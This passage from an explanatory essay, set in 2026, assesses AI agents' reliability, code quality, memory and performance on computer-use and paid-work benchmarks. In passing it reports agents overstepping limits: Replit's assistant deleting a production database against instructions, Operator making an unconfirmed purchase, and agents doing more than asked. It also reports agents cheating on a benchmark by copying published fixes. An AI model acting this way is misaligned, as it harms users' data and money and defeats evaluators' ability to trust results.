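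An upgrade can undo that learning. Toloka ran newer GPT-5.6 models on the same 711 workflows as GPT-5.5 and found that every version it compared scored lower, although two of them beat GPT-5.5 on most public benchmarks for agents. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that in two-thirds of the workflows that went from reliable success to reliable failure, the agent wrote a wrong value or did more than the job required, for example by creating duplicate records. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI companies and keeps these workflows private, so outsiders can't check the result. But it is a plausible side effect of the persistence that made the newer agents useful for long coding jobs.

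### Would maintainers merge the code?

Dependable code must pass tests, and other people must be able to understand and change it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed code that agents had written for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project.

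The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) by five models, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they normally would. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which gives a model with a 34% acceptance rate an adjusted score of 50%.

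Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which is close to what Karpathy complained about in nanochat. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

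METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. But the jobs were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, so a maintainer could review them quickly. Nobody can quickly review the 30,000 lines of Choi's design tool.

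The study shows how much a benchmark score can mislead, but its newest model was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so we can't tell from it whether the November models wrote better code. In the main analysis, the tests' pass rates also rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rates, by about 10 percentage points a year. But that difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only the models that were the best when released.

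The benchmark's tests can also be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. To look for wrongly rejected fixes, METR showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid fix for only one of the 27 problems that these patches covered, so overly strict tests don't explain much of METR's result.

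Later models still have trouble with quality. Snorkel AI publishes a "tasteful solve rate" for Senior SWE-bench, a test of senior-level engineering work. In *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. Senior SWE-bench's tasks are much harder than SWE-bench's, so the low scores don't mean that agents' code has become worse. Snorkel removed five tasks from the scoring after it detected cheating, such as copying a fix from a newer release of the same software.

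Maintenance is a further problem, since software has to keep working as it is changed. Snorkel AI also hosts SlopCode Bench, which measures how well agents cope when the requirements keep changing. GPT-5.5 had the best listed score, 28%. METR's reviewers judged each patch only once, so their decisions can't show how many bugs or security holes would have appeared after the merge.

### Failures with real consequences

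Some agents have caused real damage outside benchmarks. In 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, whose software builds apps from written requests, deleted a production database (the live data that a running service depends on), even though its instructions forbade this. The same year, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on people's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

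Rabanser and colleagues, who give both examples, say that reliability tests could have identified these weaknesses before release. Rewording the task might have shown that the agent did not always obey the ban on deleting the database, and a compliance test could have caught payments made without approval. That is easier to say in hindsight, when the relevant rules are known.

Changes outside the model would have helped too. An agent without permission to delete live data can't delete it, even if it forgets the instruction not to. Similarly, an agent can't complete a payment on its own if the payment system requires the user to press a button first.

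Both incidents happened before the November models came out. OpenAI has since published several cases of its own newer agents misbehaving, so better models did not end the problem. Such cases can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many similar jobs went well.

### What the march of nines implies

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, like Karpathy, expect each additional nine of reliability to take about as much work as the one before. This is partly why they reject a straight-line projection of their reliability trend, which would bring agents to 100% in three years. AI companies don't publish how much work each gain took, so nobody outside them can test this expectation directly.

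On OpenAI's own research tasks of two to four hours, the agents' failure rate fell from 77% in March 2026 to 54% in October. At that proportional rate, removing nine-tenths of the failures takes about 45 months. The table applies the rule to the decade forecast by extending this trend from October under two assumptions about how much work goes into reliability each year. In both cases, every nine takes the same amount of work.

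| Success rate | Same effort every year | Effort doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Mid-2029 | Spring 2028 |
| 99% | Spring 2033 | Spring 2029 |
| 99.9% | Early 2037 | Late 2029 |

The third nine would arrive a little over a decade after Karpathy's interview if effort stayed constant, but after only four years if effort doubled every year. The forecast could therefore be wrong by six years or more even if the rule is correct. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that effort, including the work agents do themselves, is growing.

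The dates are not very reliable because they extrapolate a trend from two measurements, which changes in delegation could have distorted. Flawed tasks could also keep success below 99.9% regardless of effort. The table doesn't cover week-long tasks.

### How many nines does a job need?

How many nines of reliability an agent needs depends on how long its failures take to fix. If a successful job saves two hours and a failed one takes *L* hours to fix, delegating saves time on average as long as the failure rate is below 2 / (2 + *L*). When a failure takes one hour to fix, an agent can fail almost two-thirds of the time and still save time overall. At 200 hours it has to succeed about 99% of the time, and at 2,000 hours about 99.9%.

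Backups reduce *L* by letting people undo mistakes, and restricted permissions reduce it by preventing the agent from making them. Easy checks reduce the number of failures that get through, which is why autoresearch could tolerate so many failed experiments.

Mistakes are harder to undo in live systems, since no backup can reverse a leak of personal data. For agents that work alone on high-stakes tasks, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think unreliability will stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. Aviation has a much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

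An intern doesn't meet such standards either. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Companies can employ fallible people because the companies review the work, and because most people ask when unsure and improve their work after criticism. Compared with an intern, agents are limited less by their average success rate than by their poor ability to tell their good results from their bad ones. That ability had not noticeably improved on GAIA.

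### Are agents improving only where a computer can check the work?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing a new research organization, STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly and that this will limit its effects.

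Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and AI has advanced rapidly on those. When the CRUX project gave agents open-ended research questions instead, expert reviewers rejected the papers they produced. If agents really are much worse at open-ended work, METR's time horizons are of little use for predicting when an agent could do an employee's job, because much of that job has no automatic test.

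We would expect reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to produce such a gap. METR's merge study is also consistent with this, since the agents did much better when judged by tests than when judged by maintainers.

The claim is that the gap is growing, but this evidence mostly shows that it exists. CRUX's rejected papers are a single measurement. The merge study followed several generations of models, but the sign of a widening gap became very weak when METR included only the leading ones. The poor reliability results on GAIA don't support the claim either, because every GAIA question has one checkable answer, even though the route to it is open-ended.

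The best reply is that agents may be improving just as fast on messier work, from a lower starting point. OpenAI's agents could do real research tasks only about a tenth as long as METR's chart suggests, but that length seems to have been doubling nearly as quickly. If both lengths double every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap is a delay of about one year. The gap in hours would also double every 3.6 months, even though the delay stayed the same.

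One weakness of this reply is that much of what OpenAI's researchers delegate, such as writing code or monitoring a training run, produces results that are fairly easy to check. Those tasks are messier than a benchmark but less open-ended than choosing a research question and writing a paper about it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the CRUX evaluations regularly with newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers within a year or so, a delay will look more likely than a chasm.

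## Did agents gain lasting memory?

People tolerate an intern's mistakes partly because they expect to correct each one only once. They couldn't expect that of agents in October 2025, when Karpathy told Patel, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

Karpathy thought models needed an equivalent of sleep, in which they would generate practice examples from the day's work and train on them to store the lessons in their weights. Each user might have a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without retraining all of it. Patel asked whether memory might emerge if companies trained models on long chains of sessions and rewarded them for carrying information forward. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because each session would still start from zero.

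### Four kinds of memory

In discussions of agents, "memory" can mean any of four things.

| Kind | Where the information is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text the model is currently working from | Until the session ends or the harness removes it |
| Compaction summary | A shorter text that replaces the session's history | Usually until the task ends |
| Notes | Files or a database outside the model | Until someone changes or deletes them |
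| Weights | The model itself | Until later training overwrites it |

Weights last longest, but they hold much less detail than the context window. Patel calculated that Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of its training data. For each token in its context window, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Models therefore answer questions about a book much better when the chapter is in their context window.

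So writing a note is sometimes a better way to remember something than changing the weights. A note is ideal for an exact fact, such as the name of a server, but much less suitable for an editor's sense of what a particular audience finds boring, which nobody can fully write down.

Researchers have also broadened what they count as learning. *Continual learning* used to mean training a model on one task after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also covers systems that accumulate abilities outside the model's weights. By that definition, an agent with fixed weights can learn by keeping good notes. Karpathy was asking for more, but an employer would care mainly about whether the work improved.

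### How the products remember

The simplest method is an instruction file, which the harness adds to the context window at the start of each session. Claude Code reads one named CLAUDE.md, and Codex and many other agents read AGENTS.md. The file typically describes the project, its build and test commands, and the team's conventions. People can write it themselves or have the agent draft it. More than 60,000 public projects had one by early 2026, according to the format's website, as cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026).

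A memory tool lets the model keep notes from one session to the next. The harness provides functions for creating, reading and editing files in a folder that remains after the session ends, and the model selects what to write there.

Skills are reusable instructions for one kind of job, such as preparing a software release, and they sometimes include scripts. The harness normally shows the model only a short description of each skill and loads the rest when a task needs it. An agent can therefore have many skills without filling its context window.

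Other systems save past sessions, or facts extracted from them, and search these records when a new task begins. The agent then sees only the few results that seem most relevant.

All four methods leave the model's weights unchanged. This is useful because people can read a note, correct it, delete it or give it to a different model.

### What can happen to a correction

Suppose a user tells an agent that a shop's database stores electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. For the agent to get this right next month, five things have to go well:

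1. Someone has to record the correction. If the agent only repairs the query it was working on, the lesson disappears with the session.
2. The note has to keep the restriction. "Prices are in cents" is shorter, and wrong for everything except electronics.
3. The harness has to find the note. An instruction file is always loaded, but a search for "refund totals" could miss a note about prices.
4. The agent has to apply the note only where it fits. It might divide the price of a book by 100.
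5. Someone has to update the note when the facts change. If the company converts the whole database to dollars, a note that was correct for months will start to cause errors.

A human colleague could fail at any of these steps too, but would probably be suspicious of a laptop listed at $9.99. An agent can also notice the problem if it checks the result against something other than its notes.

Researchers have described several of these failures. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) explains how a shared memory can spread a lesson too widely. For example, an agent may learn a repair rule from bugs at the limits of a range, and the harness may then insert that rule into prompts about sorting.

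The database example adapts a test from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026). Agents answered 40 questions about product reviews in an unfamiliar database, which listed prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats. A common failure was sticking to incorrect early assumptions even after feedback showed that the answers were wrong.

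### Do instruction files help?

Gloaguen and colleagues gave coding agents 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. They tested Claude Code, Codex with two different models, and Qwen Code. Each agent attempted the tasks without an instruction file and with a model-generated one. It also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file.

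On SWE-bench, the generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% and raised costs by 20%; on the new tasks, the figures were 2% and 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The files did affect how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. Projects whose files mention uv are more likely to need it, so this comparison exaggerates the effect. With files, the agents ran more tests and read more code, which explains part of the extra cost. Descriptions of how the project was organized did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

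Other setups may be cheaper. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions research on Codex agents that found savings in time and tokens.

Gloaguen and colleagues measured success by whether the code passed tests, which is a poor way to judge whether an agent remembers corrections. A file that told agents to leave Karpathy's gradient routine alone could save him much annoyance without changing any test results. The researchers do recommend the files for unusual conventions. But an instruction to use a tool is easier to follow than one to show restraint, and Karpathy found in January that written instructions did not stop agents from changing unrelated code.

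### Do agents improve over a series of tasks?

An instruction file contains what someone else has learned. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from their own experience. The researchers had Claude Code work through earlier tasks from a project in chronological order while a memory system took notes. They then froze the notes and had the agent attempt a later task three times. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model. The researchers blocked it from searching for solutions because with open web access it often found the published fix.

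They tested memory on 133 tasks that the agent had usually failed without it, and on 50 of the 211 tasks that the agent had usually solved. The table shows success rates after the longest histories, which contained 13 to 35 earlier tasks.

| Memory | Usually failed before | Usually solved before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 94.0% |
| Average of five memory systems | about 40% | 93.3% |
| Claude-Mem, the best of the five | 42.6% | 96.7% |
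| Full record of the earlier work | 39.6% | 90.0% |

If the 50 tasks are typical of the 211, the average memory system would raise success over the whole set by about 1.4 percentage points, and Claude-Mem by about 4.5. The Claude-Mem estimate is probably too high, because the best of five noisy results is likely to be partly luck.

The average gain is small partly because memory also caused failures. The researchers inspected failed attempts at tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory, and found 115 attempts in which a remembered solution had visibly misled it. Most often, the agent had applied an old fix to the wrong component or stage of the program, even after finding the right files. In other cases, it kept following its notes when the evidence contradicted them. Adding unrelated tasks to the history tended to cause more failures, but agents still benefited from useful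 notes about as often.

As with the instruction files, memory rarely helped the agent find the right files. It helped more with choosing what to change inside them. This makes sense, because an agent can search a project's code again in every session, but the code usually doesn't record which repairs someone tried and abandoned.

The agent took about 34% fewer steps with the full record of its earlier work than without memory. It seems to have reused details that summaries leave out, such as failed attempts and test results. But on the harder tasks with the longest histories, it had to process about five times as much input with the full record as with Claude-Mem.

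Lessons can carry over between kinds of programming too. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), an agent running GPT-5 mini did better on average across six coding benchmarks when it had memories from other kinds of coding tasks. Memories written as insights helped more than other types.

### Learning outside a codebase

Asawa and colleagues tested a wider range of work, including sales forecasting, poker and radio monitoring. Each task was a series of related problems with a hidden pattern to discover. In the radio task, for instance, transmitters could fall silent for long periods, so an agent had to remember channels it could no longer detect.

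The researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15/60, or 25%. The table shows average gains over the six domains.

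| System | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notes that the model rewrites as it works | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
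| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did do better than the notes and ACE, but Mem0 did as well with the same model, and the margins of error are wide.

Gains also varied widely around the average. Claude Code gained 65.1% in sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database questions. The best overall system hardly improved at poker, at adapting to a codebase or at analysing medical studies. The agent may have had little to gain from memory in the codebase because it could reread the code. That explanation doesn't apply to the medical studies, where coincidental patterns seem to have misled every system.

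The test shows that current agents can learn from experience without changing their weights, though unevenly. A gain of 25% doesn't mean that they learn a quarter as well as people, because the maximum score may be unattainable and the researchers did not measure how much a person would improve.

### Changing the weights

The main obstacle to learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys older knowledge. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on a standard set of questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, the method Karpathy had suggested, it fell by 71%. Their own method, which changes only a small number of memory slots particularly relevant to the new facts, taught the model as much and lowered the score by only 11%.

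That is a big improvement, but an employee who forgot a tenth of their general knowledge with each batch of training would still struggle to do their job. Lin has since co-founded Engram, a company that wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

Another approach, test-time training, updates some of a model's weights as it reads, so it can absorb a long text without keeping all of it in view. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon and colleagues tested this on models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. The models benefited from longer texts as much as a standard model did, and were 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. However, the updates were for the text being read, so they provided faster working memory rather than a lasting record of past work.

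*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slow ones preserve older knowledge. The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle. Versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters did better than standard models of the same size on language and reasoning tests. These models are much smaller than the ones commercial agents use, and the tests don't measure whether an agent gets better at a job.

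Some researchers expect a solution soon. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought learning by updating a model's weights closer than people assume.

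Even a working method would be awkward to sell. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), explains that companies run models cheaply by processing thousands of requests with the same weights at once. He estimates that running a separate full set of weights for one person could be 100 times less efficient. Large organizations could avoid this because they generate enough requests, and small add-ons such as LoRA might avoid it too. Safety tests before release would also mean less if the weights changed every day, and malicious users might try to teach a shared model bad behaviour.

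### Do agents need to learn on the job?

Patel (2025) had begun arguing in June 2025 that they do, after probably more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, later agreed with him, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives the fullest version of the argument. He says people are valuable because employers don't have to build a training program for every small part of their jobs. His example is a biologist who has to tell whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A company could train a model to do that, but it would have to train it again for a laboratory that prepares slides differently, and again for the next small task.

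He also points to the companies' spending on training exercises that teach models to use Excel or a web browser. He reasons that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such things on the job.

He also rejects the idea that businesses are merely slow to adopt AI. Companies hire people all the time, even though recruiting is risky and new employees take months to become useful. An AI that could do the same work would be easier to bring in, since it could read their files in minutes.

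Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered him in February 2026 in Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei argued that the training exercises are meant to produce general ability, not to cover every skill. Early language models similarly began to generalize only after training on a broad range of internet text. He said models can then learn the specifics of a job in their context window, where a million tokens "can be days of human learning".

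Amodei thought these two things might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure. He expected them to be worth trillions of dollars a year either way. He also saw a good chance that models would learn on the job within a year or two.

Amodei said that users seldom complain about Claude Code's unfamiliarity with their code. Patel replied that a codebase serves as an external memory, which most jobs don't have. Amodei thought this confirmed that a model can get what it needs by reading.

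Memory added little to coding agents' success in the experiments, so Amodei seems right that they can do a great deal without it. But that is because most of what they need is already in the files, as Patel said. An agent would have less to read in a job where much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads.

Patel's example was his own video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei expected an AI to learn those tastes by studying past episodes, earlier edits and viewers' comments, and by asking questions. Patel said that models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips, but that he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee.

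His later essay compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom plays for one session and leaves written advice for the next. No amount of advice will enable a beginner to play well at the first attempt. The analogy works for skills that people can't put into words. It is less convincing for office work in general, because a model starts out more like an experienced musician who has to learn what one band prefers, and good notes would help with that.

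The evidence on long contexts is also mixed. Keeping the full history gave the best result in *Continual Learning Bench*, as Amodei would expect. But Chen and colleagues limited their histories to 35 tasks, partly to fit them in the context window, even though their model came from a family designed for million-token contexts. A person might do 35 small tasks in a few weeks. Amodei regards making contexts much longer as an engineering problem, while Patel pointed out that context lengths had barely grown in about two years.

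Revenue so far supports Amodei's view. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold in the ten months to the end of October 2026, even though its customers' agents still relied mainly on context and notes. In December, Patel had expected significant progress on continual learning to help AI companies start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. But Anthropic's $81 billion run rate is less than 0.2% of the $50 trillion that he says the world pays in wages each year, so his claim that models can't yet replace most workers still stands.

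Their forecasts for learning itself can't be judged yet. Amodei's "year or two" runs until February 2028. Patel expected companies to release an early version in 2026 and to take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level, which is close to Karpathy's schedule. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests agents that keep notes while their weights stay fixed, called continual learning a key challenge for current harnesses.

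By late 2026, an agent could remember a correction if someone wrote it down well and the harness retrieved it later. The memory experiments cover tens of related problems, or 90 in the radio task, so they don't show whether an agent with six months of notes would be as good as Patel's editor after six months in the job.

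## Could agents do work other than coding?

In October 2025 Karpathy judged agents against an employee or an intern. Most employees don't write code, but work with documents, spreadsheets, websites and one another. By August 2026 the best agents had beaten the human score on the standard test of operating a computer, but they completed only about one in six real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept.

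### Why coding came first

AI companies can train models on huge numbers of coding tasks because tests can check the results automatically. Code is also text, which language models handle best, and much of what an agent needs to know about a project is in files it can read. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change in seconds, while an office worker can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

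Automatic checking is much harder for ordinary office software. XLANG Lab, the research group behind the computer-use test OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours checking the test's tasks before releasing them in 2024. About ten people then spent two months fixing roughly 300 further problems. The group admits in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

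One of its tasks is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. A fair checker has to accept the result whether or not the agent also changed the blank line between them. Other checks broke when websites changed their layout or blocked the agent as a bot. Faulty checks do more damage in training than in a test, because the model learns whatever they reward.

Agents also find it harder to check their own work outside coding. An agent gets an error message when it writes a broken function, but it can detect a crooked floor plan only by looking at the plan and recognizing the fault. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents doing freelance projects, traces many failures to this problem, especially in architecture and game development.

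### Can agents operate a computer?

OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of XLANG Lab's test, gives an agent a computer running Linux and a short instruction, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. The agent looks at the screen, clicks and types, and a script then checks whether the computer is in the right state. The 361 tasks involve programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to identify them as such.

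The scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies XLANG Lab's official results.

| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5, using ten attempts per task | 72.6% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |
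| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| Original study | People | About 72% |

Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 66.3% by itself, according to Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*. That was only about 3 points more than Sonnet 4.5, so November was not a turning point for computer use. A single model reached the human score in March 2026, and the best systems were far above it by summer.

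The human score is a low standard, though. XLANG Lab tested college students, some of whom were probably using unfamiliar programs, before it repaired the test's faulty tasks. The students therefore lost points on those tasks that later agents could earn.

The tasks are also very short, with people needing a median of two minutes and half the tasks taking no more than about six clicks or other actions. Epoch AI found that an agent could do 15% of the tasks by typing commands, without touching the graphical programs. It could do much of another 30% with scripts, for example by filling in a spreadsheet's blank cells with a few lines of Python. An employer wouldn't mind this if the spreadsheet was right, but Karpathy's complaint was about operating ordinary programs through the screen, and many of those have no such shortcut. Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks invalid, so scores around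 90% leave little room for meaningful improvement.

XLANG Lab responded with a much harder test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average of more than 250 agent steps per task, up from fewer than 30, and most tasks require moving information between programs. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent can earn a partial score for those it passes but must pass them all to complete the task.

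Agents score much higher when partial credit counts than when only fully completed tasks do. Steel.dev, which collects results on the test, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and 41.7% of tasks fully completed, though Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading for that run. An agent from Simular, which helped create the test, had a partial score of 73.0% and fully completed 28% of tasks. Both agents earned on average about 62% of the credit on the tasks they did not complete. Somebody would then have to find out which 38% was missing or wrong, which could take much of the 1.6 hours.

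Speed has improved along with the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% for the model on the tasks that work offline, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes a task.

### Three tests of paid work

Three newer tests measure whether the work agents produce is good enough to pay for, not just whether they can operate a computer. Each test uses a different kind of work and a different standard. Much of the comparison below comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI.

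| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor | OpenAI |
| Work | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| What the agent receives | The client's brief and the files it needs | Many files, most of them irrelevant | The request and any files it needs |
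| Grading | People decide whether a client would accept the work | An AI model checks a list of required facts | Experts choose between the agent's work and a professional's |

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects bought from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. Each project comes with the original brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. In one, an agent has to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree about 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

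In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 5 to 10 days acting out a project, sending emails, doing research and producing spreadsheets and slides. The agent gets the resulting files, about 166 of them, along with an email program, a calendar and other office tools. It then has to complete a task, such as working out a company's price-to-earnings ratio from two of the documents. It passes only if it meets every item on a grading checklist, which has about four items on average.

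*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their jobs. The agent might have to prepare a quote for a client or answer a question about a pension plan. Experts then compare the agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

| Test | Models of late 2025 | Best in February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
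|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| APEX-Agents, all items right | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 49.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| GDPval, as good or better | 71% (GPT-5.2) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | – |

Experts preferred GPT-5.2's work to that of professionals on 50% of GDPval tasks, rated the two equal on 21%, and preferred the professionals' work on 29%. In the same winter, no agent could complete even 5% of freelance projects.

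### Why the scores were so far apart

Task length alone doesn't explain why agents did better on some of these benchmarks than others. The freelance projects took people four times as long as the GDPval tasks, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, and agents did much worse on it than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that agents' success rate on the freelance projects stays flat or rises slightly as the human time increases. Agents could make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder, so they can't be applied to this kind of work.

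The type of file the work produces matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or an email, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index produced files such as 3D models, videos, architectural plans and music. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files (some had several faults). One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts. The researchers excluded some work that agents might have done well, such as server programming, because judges couldn't easily assess it in a web browser.

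The software around the models made this worse. In the early tests, agents had an hour per project and few of the programs the work required. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it used the screen.

On APEX-Agents, the difficulty is more often finding the right information. A GDPval request includes everything the agent needs, whereas an APEX agent has to work out which of 166 files are relevant. A revised version, APEX-Agents 1.1, also tests whether agents look for details that the request leaves out. Mercor (2026) found that a model might find the missing detail by searching messages in one attempt, then not look for it in the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, completing 56.3% of tasks correctly on all four attempts. In January, the best model completed 13.4% of the original tasks correctly on all eight attempts.

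Grading accounts for much of the remaining difference. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each item on an APEX list right would get four independent items all right only 66% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash satisfied 39.5% of the items on the average task but fully passed only 24.0% of tasks. On GDPval, work with an error can still win if experts think the professional's version is worse, even though a client might have sent both back.

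The people who wrote the APEX tasks tested them on leading models and adjusted them along the way, which probably made the tasks harder for those models than ordinary work would be. The tasks weren't adjusted against newer models in the same way, so some of the newer models' improvement may come from that difference.

*BankerToolBench* (2026), which introduces a rival test for investment banking, argues that APEX-Agents and GDPval leave out most of what bankers deliver. Only 17% of the APEX banking tasks require the agent to produce a file, and most of the rest require just a short answer. A junior banker normally has to produce a spreadsheet, a presentation and a memo that are consistent with one another.

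### How much of the later progress is real?

The automation rate on freelance projects nearly quadrupled between February and July 2026. An earlier report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), put Fable 5's rate at 16.1%, counting only the 218 of 240 projects tested before US export controls interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

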